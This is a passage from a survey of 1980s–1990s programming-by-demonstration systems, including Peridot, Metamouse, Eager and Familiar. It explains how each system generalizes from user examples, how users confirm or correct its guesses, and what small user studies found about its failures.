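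Myers credits Peridot's success mainly to its narrow domain, since it has to consider only relationships typical of user interfaces. Earlier programs that tidied up rough drawings also inferred relationships, but they guessed wrong too often, and users had trouble finding out what the program had done and fixing it. Peridot asks before it acts, shows the result immediately and can undo it.

Peridot's domain is also narrow in a way that Myers emphasizes less. It handles only objects that it can treat as upright boxes, as Kurlander and Feiner (1991) point out in *Inferring Constraints from Multiple Snapshots*. When shapes can tilt and bend, far more relationships are possible, and a single example gives little indication of which ones matter. In one of their drawings, a rhombus should keep two of its corners in place while its sides change length, and a nearby line should move but keep its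 length. A still picture doesn't show these requirements. Peridot rarely has this problem because menus and check boxes are made of upright boxes.

### What confirmation misses

Asking the user removes an error only if the user can tell from the question that the guess is wrong. With the "centered-horizontally" rule, the user may not be able to tell. Suppose a designer draws a rectangle 60 pixels wide in the middle of one that is 100 pixels wide, leaving 20 pixels on each side. Peridot's constraint fixes the margins, so if the outer rectangle later grows to 200 pixels, the inner one stretches to 160. A designer who was drawing an icon on a button would want it to stay 60 pixels wide, with margins of 70. Both versions are "centered", so a designer who is asked only whether the rectangle should be centered will answer "yes" to either.

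The two versions look identical on the example, so seeing the result immediately doesn't help the designer tell them apart. The designer would have to resize the outer rectangle to discover the difference. Peridot allows this at any time, and undo makes it safe, but the designer first has to suspect that something is wrong. Socrates, the photo-editing program, builds its questions around such differences.

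A more general problem with Peridot's questions is that a designer can mistake them for descriptions of the current drawing. Peridot asks about a relationship only after checking that it holds, at least approximately, so a designer who reads the question this way will always find that the answer is "yes". The question is meant to establish whether the relationship should still hold when the drawing changes. A designer can easily confirm that two rectangles happen to be the same size and forget that this will keep their sizes equal from then on.

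In practice, people tended to answer "yes" to every question because they assumed that the computer knew what it was doing. Myers had observed that users of Peridot "did not seem to mind" its occasional wrong guesses, but this is less reassuring if some of them had accepted those guesses. Better wording would help somewhat, but Cypher and colleagues warn that such questions can be hard to phrase so that users understand them, and may interfere with the work.

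Some errors never lead to a question. Any property without a constraint keeps its value from the drawing. If a designer draws the border of a menu so loosely that no rule matches, Peridot asks nothing and the border stays the same size. The menu looks fine until an application calls it with longer words. SmallStar's users could at least read its defaults, but designers using Peridot normally have no program to read.

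Kurlander and Feiner's graphical editor, Chimera, avoids both the questions and the program. The user arranges the objects, takes a snapshot, rearranges them and takes another. Chimera keeps only the relationships that hold in every snapshot. For the icon on the button, a second snapshot with the wider button and an icon still 60 pixels wide would rule out fixed margins. The user doesn't have to understand a sentence about constraints, but does have to produce a second arrangement that differs in the right respects. In one of Kurlander and Feiner's examples, a drawing of a desk lamp, a relationship that held by coincidence in two snapshots kept the lamp from moving as intended, and they needed a third snapshot to rule it out.

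Other designers kept Peridot's single example but changed how the system asks for confirmation. Karsenty, Landay and Weikart (1992), in *Inferring Graphical Constraints with Rockit*, objected that Peridot's users had to answer questions continually. In Rockit, as the user drags an object, it drifts toward the position set by the most likely constraint, while a symbol and a sound indicate the constraint's type. The user accepts by letting the object snap into place, or presses a key to see the next candidate. To attach a label to the bottom corner of a slider, the user might pass over "centered below the box" and "aligned with the bottom of the box" before reaching "connected to the corner". Refusing a guess is about as easy as accepting it, which may make users less likely to say yes out of habit, though Karsenty and colleagues had not yet run formal user tests. Another system, Eager, asks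 the user no questions.

Myers became more cautious. His next project, Garnet, was a large set of tools for building interfaces that included Lapidary, a direct successor to Peridot. Myers explains in *Garnet* that designers using Lapidary choose constraints from menus because his group considered inferring them "too risky for the first version". Another Garnet tool, a spreadsheet for writing constraints as formulas, asks the user only when a wrong guess would be hard to correct. If the user points at an object while writing a formula, the tool inserts its best guess at the intended property, which is easy to delete. It asks before changing property names throughout a copied formula.

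Gilt, a Garnet tool for arranging buttons, sliders and text in a window, brought back guessing about layout. It guesses a new object's style from those the designer has defined by example, whereas Peridot used a fixed set of rules. Designers can have Gilt apply the best match at once and press "Try Again" if they don't like the result, or have it show all the matching styles first, with the most likely one selected. The list at least lets a designer see that several generalizations fit, which a yes-or-no question about one of them does not reveal.

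## Metamouse: choosing the features that matter from one example

Like Peridot, Metamouse works in a drawing program and uses built-in rules to generalize from a single example. Peridot can propose only the relationships in its rules, whereas Metamouse relies mainly on whether objects touch. Users have to show other relationships by drawing extra lines and boxes, much as a drafter uses a ruler. Maulsby and Witten, in *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration* (1993), concede that Peridot's ready-made constraints are more efficient but argue that Metamouse is easier to extend because users can invent their own constructions.

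### A turtle that works by touch

The drawing program has only boxes and lines. To teach Metamouse a repetitive task, the user starts a lesson and edits a drawing as usual, while a small turtle called Basil moves to each edit. Maulsby and Witten use "Basil" for the character that users see and "Metamouse" for the system behind it. New users read a one-page biography of Basil, which explains how the turtle learns about positions through touch.

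After each action, Metamouse records the turtle's position, the distance and approximate direction of the move, and every point where the selected object touches another. It does not record whether objects line up, how far apart they are, or whether two other objects touch each other. To teach Metamouse about a chain of boxes, the user has to select one box after another so that it records each link.

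This restriction keeps the number of candidate procedures manageable. *Teaching a Mouse How to Draw* (Maulsby and Witten, 1989) gives the example of a user who wants to move several objects to the same distance from a reference point. If the user draws a line as a ruler, with one end on the reference point, each object can stop when its center touches the other end. Without the ruler, the system would have to compare the final positions and discover that their distance from the reference point is constant, which is much harder. The user would also have to judge the distance by eye, so the examples would contain errors.

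Maulsby and Witten already knew that most people do not draw this way. They had recorded people doing seven or eight tasks in an hour with MacDraw, a popular drawing program. With one exception, uncoached novices drew few or no construction lines and measured by eye. Coached novices began to draw them unprompted after three or four tasks but still needed advice throughout.

Metamouse therefore prompts users to make constructions. If they put the end of a line somewhere and no touch explains the position, Metamouse opens a dialog box asking why they stopped there. They can answer that the line should always stop at that place, that it should always move that far, that Metamouse should ask on each run, or that they forgot to draw a construction. These prompts are one way to get ordinary users to meet the felicity conditions.

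### Sorting a bar chart

In Maulsby and Witten's main example, a user wants to arrange a chart's four bars, which share a baseline, from shortest to tallest. Metamouse has no concept of height, but the user can draw a horizontal line below the bars and move it upward. The first top it reaches belongs to the shortest bar.

The user first draws a short line at the left of the screen, the spacer, which sets the gap between bars. Its ends touch nothing, so Metamouse assumes that someone will set its position on each run. The user then draws the horizontal line, called the sweepline. Metamouse makes the same assumption about it, but the user replies that the line should always start in the same place. The user then drags the sweepline up to the top of the shortest bar.

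At that height the line also crosses the three taller bars. Metamouse records eight touches, two for each bar. It puts black tacks on the touches that it rates as important and white tacks on the others:

| Bar, from left to right | Where the sweepline touches it | Metamouse's tacks | After the user's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, twice as tall as the second | Midpoints of both sides | Black | White |
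| Second, the shortest | Both top corners | Black | Black |
| Third | Elsewhere on both sides | White | White |
| Fourth | Elsewhere on both sides | White | White |

The first bar happens to be exactly twice as tall as the shortest bar, so the line meets the midpoints of its sides. Metamouse rates midpoints as highly as corners, so it marks both with black tacks. The user clicks on those two tacks to turn them white.

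The user then drags the shortest bar to the spacer. The bar and the spacer touch other objects, but Metamouse puts a black tack only where they meet each other. Finally, the user moves the spacer to the other side of the bar, ready for the next bar.

When the user picks up the sweepline again, Metamouse detects a repetition and offers to do the next step. The user accepts and confirms that the search should go upward, and Metamouse moves the line to the next-shortest bar. Sorting four bars takes 24 steps, six for each bar. The user performs the first seven and Metamouse the other 17, asking for approval as it goes. When it finds no more bars, it asks the user to demonstrate what remains. The user deletes the sweepline and the spacer, then ends the lesson.

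Metamouse starts predicting after a single repeated action partly because people demonstrate untidily. Witten and Maulsby (1988) found a lot of extraneous activity in a pilot experiment. The people in the MacDraw recordings tried things and undid them, switched methods halfway through, or made useless moves while they thought. Once Metamouse takes over, the user has fewer chances to do the same step differently.

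The finished program can sort any number of bars if they all stand on the same baseline. It selects bars by the position of their tops, which matches their height only when they share a baseline. If the bars stood at different levels, Metamouse would put them in the wrong order without detecting a problem. This error could not appear in the demonstration because all four bars were on the baseline.

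### How Metamouse rates a touch

Metamouse uses fewer than 20 rules to assign each touch one of eight levels of significance. It first checks whether the action caused the touch or the objects were already touching. A new touch is more likely to explain why the user stopped at that point.

The rules also consider how much freedom of movement a touch leaves. A corner that must meet another corner has none. A corner that must lie on an edge can still slide along it, which is one degree of freedom. Two edges that must touch have two degrees of freedom.

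Finally, the rules check whether earlier steps have already determined which objects are involved. A touch with a known object narrows down where to go more than a touch with an object Metamouse still has to find.

Maulsby and Witten call the highest level "determining". A touch at this level, such as the contact between the shortest bar and the spacer, involves particular objects and particular points on them, so it fixes the position exactly. The lowest level, "trivial", is for touches that hold by definition. Metamouse treats all the highest-rated touches in the current action as constraints that it must satisfy whenever it repeats the action. If none is above the trivial level, or the user rejects them all, it uses the absolute screen position instead.

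In the sweepline step, the drag caused all eight touches, and all four bars were new to Metamouse. The touches differ only in their degrees of freedom. Four involve a corner or a midpoint, and the other four could occur anywhere along a side. The first four tie for the highest rating, so Metamouse keeps them all, including the two on the wrong bar.

If the user had left those two tacks black, the sweepline would have had to stop at a height where it met the top of one bar and the midpoints of another. For bars on a common baseline, this is possible only if one is exactly twice as tall as the other. The step would therefore fail on the second bar unless the chart contained another such pair. Metamouse could not distinguish this failure from a normal ending, because the loop normally ends when the step fails.

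The tacks avoid one difficulty with Peridot's questions. A user of Metamouse can see on the drawing which features the system has chosen, and can reject one without interpreting a sentence about constraints. But a tack shows only that a touch matters. Metamouse has no way to show the user what role it has assigned to the object, such as "the next box above the line".

The tacks can also become out of date. If a later step needs an object that Metamouse first found through an unimportant touch, the system reclassifies that touch as a constraint, on the assumption that it was not accidental. Maulsby and Witten note that the system does this without notifying the user, even when this reverses the user's decision.

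### Variables, loops and branches

To repeat a step on another bar, Metamouse has to replace the bar in the example with a variable. For each object in an action, it checks whether the object appeared in an earlier step. If so, it reuses that object's variable and marks it "value unchanged". Otherwise it creates a new variable, which it marks "find" if the object was already in the drawing and "create" if the user has just drawn it.

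When the user drags the sweepline to the shortest bar, the sweepline is "value unchanged" and the bar is "find". The resulting data description is roughly "a box above the turtle's previous position that this step has not yet used". Because Metamouse has to search for the bar, it also treats the upward direction as a constraint and takes the first suitable bar in that direction.

Metamouse then compares the generalized action with the kinds of action it has already learned. The operation type, constraints and required variables must all match, but Metamouse ignores unimportant touches. Maulsby and Witten tried less strict matching, but it led to too many false predictions.

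Direction is the only feature that Metamouse generalizes over several examples. In one task, the user moves boxes horizontally until their corners touch a sloping guideline. The first box has to move right and the second left, but Metamouse can still recognize the two moves as the same step.

The program itself is a set of production rules. Each rule has a context, which is one or more actions that have just happened, and a prediction of the next action. After the user has moved the first bar, the main rules are as follows. The names are Maulsby and Witten's, since Metamouse uses labels such as "G42":

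```
R4   SelectSweepline  ->  DragToBoxTop
R5   DragToBoxTop     ->  SelectBox
R6   SelectBox        ->  DragBox
R7   DragBox          ->  SelectSpacer
R8   SelectSpacer     ->  DragSpacer
R9   DragSpacer       ->  (ask for a demonstration)
```

When the user picks up the sweepline for the second time, Metamouse changes R9 to "DragSpacer -> SelectSweepline". Rules R4 to R9 now form a circuit, which is how Metamouse represents a loop. After the last bar, the program cannot carry out DragToBoxTop, so the user demonstrates how to finish. This adds three rules and changes R8:

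```
R10  DragToBoxTop fails     ->  DeleteSweepline
R11  DeleteSweepline        ->  SelectSpacer
R8   DragBox, SelectSpacer  ->  DragSpacer
R12  SelectSpacer           ->  DeleteSpacer
```

R8 has to change because the user has now selected the spacer in two situations. Inside the loop, the user then dragged it, but at the end the user deleted it. The original R8 would predict dragging in both cases.

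Metamouse resolves such conflicts by lengthening a rule's context, and it tries this on the older rule first. Inside the loop, DragBox always came just before SelectSpacer, so Metamouse adds DragBox to R8's context. The longer context matches every earlier case but not the new one, where the user had just deleted the sweepline. R12 can keep its short context as long as R8 takes precedence when both match.

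Suppose the user had resized one of the bars, rather than dragging it, before selecting the spacer. DragBox would then not cover all the earlier cases, so Metamouse would leave R8 unchanged and lengthen the new rule to "DeleteSweepline, SelectSpacer -> DeleteSpacer". It can always find a context that separates two rules, because in the worst case it can use the entire history of the lesson.

If the user rejects a prediction and demonstrates something else, Metamouse treats the rejection as a negative example and lengthens a context in the same way. It never has to determine whether the predicted action was a mistake or merely wrong for that situation. But a faulty rule may stay in the program and fire again later.

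Metamouse is also limited in how it handles conditional branches. It can take a different path when it cannot satisfy an action's constraints, as at the end of the sort, but it cannot learn to choose different next steps depending on how an action succeeded.

### In what sense this is explanation-based

Metamouse generalizes each action from one example. Maulsby and Witten call this "a classic use of explanation-based learning", because a theory of the domain picks out the touches that will identify an equivalent situation later. Metamouse learns loops and branches by comparing several actions, which is similarity-based generalization.

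The term originally had a stricter meaning. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, require a system to start with a definition of the concept it is learning and use its domain knowledge to prove that the example fits the definition. In their main example, a red box sits on a blue end table, and the system must learn to recognize when it is safe to stack one object on another. Stacking is defined as safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter.

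The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so the system calculates a weight of 0.1. A default rule gives any end table a weight of 5. The box is therefore lighter, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't use the colors, so the system drops them. It concludes that an object can safely go on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

Metamouse has no definition of a sorted chart, or of any other goal, so it cannot prove that an example achieves one. Its rules are based only on a general expectation that some touches are more informative than others. This is why it failed to exclude the coincidence at the midpoints. A proof that the sweepline had reached the shortest bar would not have used the midpoints of a taller one, just as the proof about stacking did not use the colors.

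The user supplies the rest of the explanation. By drawing the sweepline, the user turns "the shortest bar" into "the first bar whose top the line reaches", which Metamouse can represent. Maulsby and Witten acknowledge that this differs from conventional explanation-based learning, where the system is responsible for the explanation. Myers and colleagues note in their glossary that a system with only touch relations in its vocabulary can still represent height implicitly, through a procedure that tests for touches. But someone has to think of that procedure, and the rating rules do not help.

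### Seven people teach Basil

Early reports were optimistic that users could teach the system. *Inducing Procedures Interactively* (1988), Maulsby's master's thesis, states that tests showed the teaching metaphor was easy to understand, although the system was not yet complete. For their 1989 paper, Maulsby and Witten ran a pilot version on recordings of people using the drawing program. In a task that involved spacing boxes evenly, the system correctly predicted 12 of the 35 steps in the first recording and all 27 in the second. This showed that the learning method could work with suitable demonstrations, but Maulsby and Witten had not yet properly evaluated how people would interact with the system.

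The Metamouse study had four pilot subjects and three experimental subjects. The seven were three programmers, three geologists and a graphic designer. The geologists had never used a drawing program, but years of contour mapping had made them very good at aligning and spacing things by eye, so they had little reason to want construction lines.

Everyone read the one-page manual and attempted the same six tasks. In the first two, users squeezed and moved boxes to match their neighbors, which needed no constructions. The next two, spacing boxes evenly and sorting them by height, were the hardest. In the last two, users aligned boxes to a sloping line and rearranged an organization chart, reconnecting its lines afterwards.

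Users did each task first without Basil, then with it, and then without it again. Maulsby and Witten compared the second and third runs, so that any benefit from practice would favor the run without Basil. A facilitator helped people learn the tasks but gave no advice on how to teach Basil. The program often crashed, so some lessons took several attempts.

Maulsby and Witten stopped after seven people because they found the evidence for changing the system overwhelming. They judged the observations and interviews more useful than the measurements, and their chapter reports anecdotes rather than times. The study had too few people and too unreliable a program to show how often users in general would succeed. It gives better evidence of why the participants failed, since several of the failures follow directly from the design.

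Most users, especially the programmers, at first expected Basil to detect simple relationships such as equal spacing, despite what the manual said. They understood the problem as soon as they tried to teach the spacing task, and from then on all but one consistently anticipated the need for constructions. They readily drew a line to align boxes and, with a little more thought, made boxes to use as spacers. Some constructions only partly specified what the user wanted. For example, one person drew a horizontal line through all the boxes to suggest horizontal spacing, which gave Metamouse no information about the size of the gaps.

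Moving tools were much harder to invent. Only one person made one, a programmer who built a sweepline to align boxes to the sloping line. *Metamouse on Trial* (1991), the full report on the study, also concludes that people learn to use static constructions rather than dynamic ones. This is a serious limitation because the sorting example depends on a moving line.

None of the users believed that Basil knew about height. They were right, but this did not help them with the sorting task. They thought they had to express height in terms of touch and could not see how. Several said they would rather give a verbal command.

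Users had also read in the manual about searching along a direction, but they didn't apply the idea to sorting. In other tasks, they often picked the nearest box instead of the next one along an axis, and still assumed that Basil would work through the whole set. But if their choices happened to suggest a leftward search, Metamouse might miss boxes on the right until further examples made the direction more general.

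Metamouse's failures to predict bothered users more than its early predictions. Nobody complained that it predicted too readily, and few complained about its mistakes. Maulsby and Witten suspect that users didn't mind because they were too busy trying to invent constructions.

### When a construction prevents a loop

Users could not have worked out the most damaging problem from the manual. Metamouse assigns "find" to an object only the first time the object appears in a lesson. If the first step of a loop involves only objects from earlier in the lesson, all of their variables are "value unchanged". On the next pass, Metamouse matches the step only to those same objects, so it does not recognize the step when the user repeats it on a different box.

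The sorting example avoids this problem because the sweepline starts below the bars, so the shortest bar is new when the line reaches it. The line crosses the other three bars at the same time, but this doesn't matter because only the first object in the loop has to be new.

One less fortunate user followed the manual's advice to make a construction, and drew a wedge-shaped tool with a line that initially passed through most of the boxes. Metamouse had therefore already encountered those boxes when the user started working on them, and it could not learn to select them one after another.

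The same limitation affects tasks that people divide into several passes. If bars are not on a common baseline, the obvious solution is to align them and then sort them. Metamouse cannot learn both loops in one lesson, because the second loop would start with bars that the first had already moved. The user has to teach alignment and sorting as separate tasks.

With the organization chart, Metamouse requires the user to move one box and reconnect its line before going on to the next box. Nearly all users instead tried the natural approach of moving all the boxes first and then reconnecting all the lines. One user guessed that Basil "cannot remember which parts go with which", which was close to the truth. But most users were completely confused whenever Metamouse failed to form a loop.

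This part of the evidence does not depend much on the number of subjects, because Maulsby and Witten can derive the limitation from the way Metamouse handles variables. They call it "a rather bizarre restriction". A better manual might have helped with sweeplines, and they admit that one page of instructions and less than ten minutes of experience before the two hardest tasks may have been too little training. It is less clear how a story about a short-sighted turtle could have prepared users for a rule about which objects a loop may begin with. *Metamouse on Trial* describes the rules for such loops as inadequate and not adequately revealed by the metaphor.

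### Corrections that do not change the rules

Users expected Basil to learn from one example and keep improving with more. Maulsby and Witten conclude that Metamouse could not improve in this way on the features of an individual action. Rejecting a prediction can change which action the system predicts next, but not how it rates touches. When the user demonstrates the correct action, the same rules analyze it and may produce the same wrong generalization.

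The sweepline shows how a second example can go unused. Suppose the user overlooked the black tacks on the first bar, then demonstrated moving the line to the second-shortest bar. This time there is no coincidence, so only the two top corners get black tacks. A system that compared the two examples could detect that the midpoints occurred only in the first, and drop them.

Metamouse instead requires a strict match. The first drag has four constraints and the second has two, so Metamouse would store the second as a new kind of action and leave the first unchanged. The rest of the lesson might go well, but the first step would still require a bar exactly twice as tall as another, so it would probably fail when the user ran the program on a different chart.

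The user could prevent this by clicking on the tacks, which override the rules. But they would have to notice the coincidence at the time, and people busy inventing constructions may not look closely.

Maulsby and Witten concluded that constructions are useful but should not be the only way to teach, since few people have strong intuitions about them. They proposed a better model of sets, the ability to revise any generalization, and more relationships, such as relative size, distance and alignment. They also wanted the system to accept and produce verbal descriptions. But Metamouse had grown to 11,000 lines of code, and in *The Turvy Experience* Maulsby judged it too big and full of bugs to extend. He therefore tested the next design, Turvy, with a hidden researcher playing the part of the system.

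## Eager: finding the pattern across repetitions

Metamouse relied on its users to answer questions and approve its steps. Eager, which Allen Cypher built at Apple, never prompts the user for information. It runs in the background while people use HyperCard, a program for making "stacks" of cards that hold text and buttons, and looks for repetition in their actions. When it finds some, a picture of a cat appears on the screen, and Eager starts highlighting in green each menu item, button or piece of text it predicts the user will choose next. Cypher calls this technique anticipation.

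The user can carry on working. An action that matches the highlight confirms Eager's guess. Any other action rejects the guess and gives Eager a negative example, which it uses to look for a different generalization. Once users trust the predictions, they click on the cat and choose "Finish The Task", and Eager writes and runs a program that does the rest.

Eager's users don't have to decide in advance to record a task. Users of macro recorders are often several steps into a task before they realize they should have recorded it, as Cypher (1990) points out in *Method for programming by example*, a patent application for Eager's technique.

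### A list of subject lines

In Cypher's main example, a user has a stack of mail messages, one to a card, and wants a numbered list of their subjects. The user copies the first subject, goes to the list, types "1. " and pastes, then does the same for the second message and moves on to the third. HyperCard reports roughly these events:

```
 1  copy words 2 to 3 of line 1, card 2   (Trial info)
 2  go to the list
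 3  type "1. "
 4  paste
 5  go to the next message
 6  copy words 2 to 5 of line 1, card 3   (Some more good ideas)
 7  go to the list
 8  type "2. "
 9  paste
10  go to the next message
```

Whenever a new event arrives, Eager searches back through the history for a similar one. Two events are similar if they use the same type of command and their objects fit a regular pattern. If event 6 is similar to event 1, for example, Eager treats events 1 to 5 as the first iteration and event 6 as the start of the second. It then compares event 7 with event 2, event 8 with event 3, and so on. If every pair fits a pattern, Eager has found a loop.

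In this example, that happens after event 10. The cat appears, Eager extends each pattern by one step, and the subject of the third message turns green. As the user continues, Eager correctly anticipates the typing of "3. ", the paste, and the move to the fourth message. The user then clicks on the cat.

Eager needs two levels of description to highlight what the user is about to do. It looks for patterns in high-level events, such as "set the style of button 5 to transparent", but a user performs that event as five actions: choosing the button tool, clicking on the button, opening a dialog box, selecting the style and clicking "OK". The highlighting has to follow those five actions.

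### What counts as a pattern

For numbers, Eager looks for constants, consecutive integers and linear sequences, with some tolerance where people may have been imprecise. It matches 50, 72, 91 to 20i + 30, which gives 50, 70 and 90, to within 2. For screen coordinates the tolerance is 4 pixels, because users position objects by eye.

The tolerance adds some ambiguity. The rule 21i + 29 gives 50, 71 and 92, which fits the same three numbers more closely. By the tenth object, the two rules differ by 9 pixels.

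Eager splits text into runs of letters, digits, delimiters and spaces, and looks for a pattern in each part. Between "1. " and "2. " only the digit changes, so the next item should be "3. ". It also recognizes alphabetical order, changes in capitalization and spacing, and familiar series such as the days of the week and Roman numerals.

An object can often fit several patterns at once, so the application's developer specifies the order in which Eager tries the object's properties. For HyperCard's cards the order is number, then name, then ID. Suppose a user cuts card 3, called "Monday", and card 4, called "Tuesday", from a stack in which card 5 is "Thursday" and card 6 is "Wednesday". Eager tries the numbers first, finds that they are consecutive, and predicts that the user will cut "Thursday" next. If the developer had put names first, Eager would predict "Wednesday". Two examples aren't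 enough to determine which pattern the user meant, so Eager relies on the developer's order, which is the same for every user and task.

The subject lines are harder to match because both selections start at word 2, but one ends at word 3 and the other at word 5. Eager can find the pattern only because HyperCard also reports the length of each line. The first line has three words and the second has five, so both selections run from the second word to the last.

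Several other rules fit the same two selections. For example, the end of the selection could be advancing by two words each time, so the next selection would be words 2 to 7. Eager can represent linear sequences like this, and two examples can never rule them out because any two numbers lie on a line. Cypher doesn't explain how Eager ranks this rule below "the last word", but if Eager chose the linear rule, the next message would expose the mistake unless its subject line had seven words.

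The user might also have meant "everything after the label 'Subject:'". Eager does not test this rule because it compares the selected words and their positions, not the text next to them. This causes no errors as long as the label is always one word, but if some messages had a longer label, such as "Forwarded subject:", Eager would copy part of the label into the list.

### Untidy demonstrations

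Eager's users don't know they are giving a demonstration, so they have no reason to follow the felicity conditions. Eager uses further information from the developer to handle some of the resulting problems.

Some commands supersede earlier ones. If a user selects one piece of text and then another, Eager removes the first selection from the history, which gets rid of stray clicks. Other commands "chain" together. HyperCard has many ways to reach a card, such as stepping forward, jumping to the end or picking from a display of recent cards, and Eager treats any sequence of these as a single move. It looks for a pattern only in which card the user reached or how many cards away it was.

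Eager can tolerate a user going one card too far and coming back, but only for the kinds of command that a developer has listed. An extra paste or a stray deletion still breaks the match. *Domain-Independent Programming by Demonstration in Existing Applications*, by Paynter and Witten, slightly overstates this limit when it describes Eager as unable to tolerate mistakes in demonstrations.

### Seven people who were told nothing

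Cypher tested Eager on seven people, who each had three repetitive tasks to do. Nobody told them that Eager existed. Three clicked on the icon as soon as it appeared. Another three noticed it, did several more steps by hand, and then clicked. Comments from these three suggest that they had worked out what the highlighting meant; one said it was "almost as if it's suspecting what I want to do". The seventh did everything by hand.

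The subjects did 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17, even though subjects used different strategies and sometimes changed methods partway through. For example, one subject stepped to the end of a stack with the "Next" button and later switched to the "Last" command.

This is good evidence that Eager could find loops in the work of people who weren't trying to teach it. It is weaker evidence that the finished programs did what people wanted, a question Cypher left to a planned field study. The three who clicked immediately had not checked any predictions, and anticipation protects users only if they check them. Cypher wondered whether some people would keep clicking without checking even after long use.

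All the subjects were uneasy about giving up control when Eager took over, which Cypher considered the most striking result. In response, he made Eager save a copy of any stack before modifying it and added an optional stepping mode, in which it pauses for confirmation before each action. This mode brings back the kind of interruption that Eager was meant to avoid, but only after the user has asked for help.

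The other changes were smaller. Eager had sometimes appeared too early, after detecting a trivial pattern, so it now waits for two complete iterations, or three if the pattern is very simple. The icon is now green because some people had not connected it with the green highlights, and it moves when it first appears because others had missed it. The original icon was a seated man who clapped whenever he anticipated an iteration correctly. This confused people, so Cypher replaced him with the cat.

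### What a green highlight cannot show

Cypher preferred highlighting to written descriptions because users don't have to translate a concrete prediction. "Button 3" is easier to check than "button i". However, several rules can predict the same next item. In a workshop paper, Cypher (1991) gives an example in which a user moves button 1 from (0, 21) to (80, 21) and button 2 from (16, 50) to (96, 50), and he lists four generalizations that fit, one of which requires both buttons to have the name "Next Step". To see how they differ, suppose that button 3 is called "Help" and is at (50, 120), while button 4 is called "Next Step" and is at (32, 79):

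| Generalization | Next button to move | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Move button i 80 pixels to the right | Button 3 | (130, 120) |
| Move button i right to horizontal position 80 + 16(i − 1) | Button 3 | (112, 120) |
| Move the button at the next position in the series, here (32, 79), 80 pixels to the right | Button 4 | (112, 79) |
| Move every button called "Next Step" 80 pixels to the right | Button 4 | (112, 79) |

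If button 3 turns green, a user who wanted to move only the "Next Step" buttons can see that Eager is wrong. But button 3 would be highlighted under either of the first two rules, so clicking it would confirm whichever one Eager had chosen. The last two rules also give the same destination, so the user would have to keep working by hand until their results differed, without knowing how long that might take.

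The end of the loop is a more serious gap because the user never gets to check it. Anticipation shows only the next step, and Cypher acknowledges that it cannot show when the program will stop. He imagines someone who expects a system to delete all the documents in a folder and watches it go on to delete every document on the disk.

Eager uses information about the software it is automating to decide where a loop should stop. In the patent application's example, a user merges two stacks of addresses by repeatedly cutting the top card of one and pasting it at the end of the other. On each pass, the generated loop checks whether the card it is about to cut is the only one left. If it is, the program finishes that pass and stops. The user has not demonstrated this test, which Eager derives from the information that a card is part of a stack and that every stack has a last card. Similarly, a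 loop that creates buttons in a column stops at the bottom of the card.

When containers sit inside other containers, Eager stops at the end of the smallest one. Cypher calls this conservative, and it would prevent the disk disaster. But it is not conservative for users who want to stop earlier. Someone who needed only the first ten subject lines would get all of them, and no highlight before the click could have shown that this would happen. This hardly matters when listing subjects, but it would if the task were deleting messages. Cypher thought it would be reasonable to ask users whether to continue into the next container, though that would have been an exception to his own rule.

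### Why Eager has no branches

Eager cannot learn conditionals or nested loops. Metamouse could learn some conditionals, but its users deliberately started a lesson and would answer questions. Eager has to infer from ordinary activity whether there is a task to learn.

Eager treats any failed match as proof that the user isn't repeating anything. This is sometimes wrong, because the user may have reached a case that needs different treatment, or may be following a rule that no program could find. Cypher's example is someone going through an address list and deleting the names of people who are no longer friends. But if Eager allowed for these cases, it could treat almost any mismatch as a branch or a personal decision, and it would find loops everywhere. Cypher attributes part of Eager's success to this restriction, and Eager did handle almost all of HyperCard's commands. In his 1991 conference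 paper on Eager, Cypher wrote that he was working on an extension with conditionals and nested loops, and that it would need a redesigned interface.

Eager also misses repetitions that are spread out over time, such as inserting the date at the top of every new letter. *Learning Users' Habits to Automate Repetitive Tasks*, by Ruvini and Dony, argues that this is a significant limitation because people often do other things between repetitions. Their own system, APE, assists programmers. In one example, a programmer backs up the code called "area" from the class Circle, does some unrelated work, and later backs up "area" from the class Diamond. APE infers that the programmer wants to back up "area" from every class in the same category. It can help sooner than a system that waits for consecutive repetitions, but it also makes a larger guess, since the programmer may have wanted to back up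 only those two.

### Familiar: the same idea in ordinary software

Eager depended on an application that could report events in detail and highlight items on request. Cypher's team had to add 5,000 lines of code to HyperCard for this, and Eager needed another 800 lines describing HyperCard's commands. The team also connected Eager to a spreadsheet, but much less completely.

Gordon Paynter's system, Familiar, worked with unmodified Macintosh programs. It relied on AppleScript, a scripting language through which some programs could already report the user's actions and carry out commands (Paynter, 2000, *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration*). Familiar could use a new program as soon as it was installed, if the program supported both functions.

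This generality has drawbacks. Green highlighting requires knowledge of each application, so Familiar instead lists the whole next iteration in a separate window, as English-like commands such as *select file "apple" of folder "fruit"*. Users also have to choose "Begin Recording" before they start.

In one of Paynter's examples, a user is arranging the files in a folder in a row, and has moved "plum" and then "peach". Familiar first looks for a repeating sequence of commands, and then predicts the details of each command separately, using several simple methods. One method repeats the last value, so it predicts "peach" again. Another continues through the folder and predicts "apple", the first file in alphabetical order that the user hasn't moved. Familiar estimates how likely each prediction is to be right, using rules that a learning algorithm derived from earlier tasks. It gives "peach"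 0% and "apple" 7.3%, so it displays "apple", which is correct. Familiar shows only the most likely prediction, while some later systems combine votes from several candidates.

Familiar can also ignore stray actions that no developer has listed. It takes the type of the most recent command, treats each earlier occurrence of that type as the end of an iteration, and keeps the commands that appear in every iteration. One user converting image files moved a window out of the way during the second iteration. That command was missing from the first iteration, so Familiar dropped it and found the right six-step cycle.

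Familiar can also learn a limited kind of conditional. Paynter and Witten describe a user sorting documents into one folder for word-processor files and another for spreadsheets. Familiar first predicts a cycle that creates a new "spreadsheets" folder every time. The user rejects this by clicking "Change Cycle", and Familiar correctly proposes selecting and moving a file. It then wrongly predicts that a word-processor file will go into the spreadsheets folder. After the user demonstrates the correct move, Familiar finds that the destination depends on the kind of file. The condition can change where a file goes, but every iteration must have the same steps, and Familiar cannot learn nested loops.

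Familiar relies on the user to decide when to stop, by typing in the number of iterations. This works well for six files, which the user can count. In the sorting example, the user types 1000, and Familiar stops after 135 iterations because it has no files left to predict. When copying files to floppy disks, it continues until a full disk causes an error. Paynter suggested that each prediction method could also propose an endpoint and give a reason for it, such as reaching the last file or the edge of the window, but he had not built this.

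### Ten people with a choice of tools

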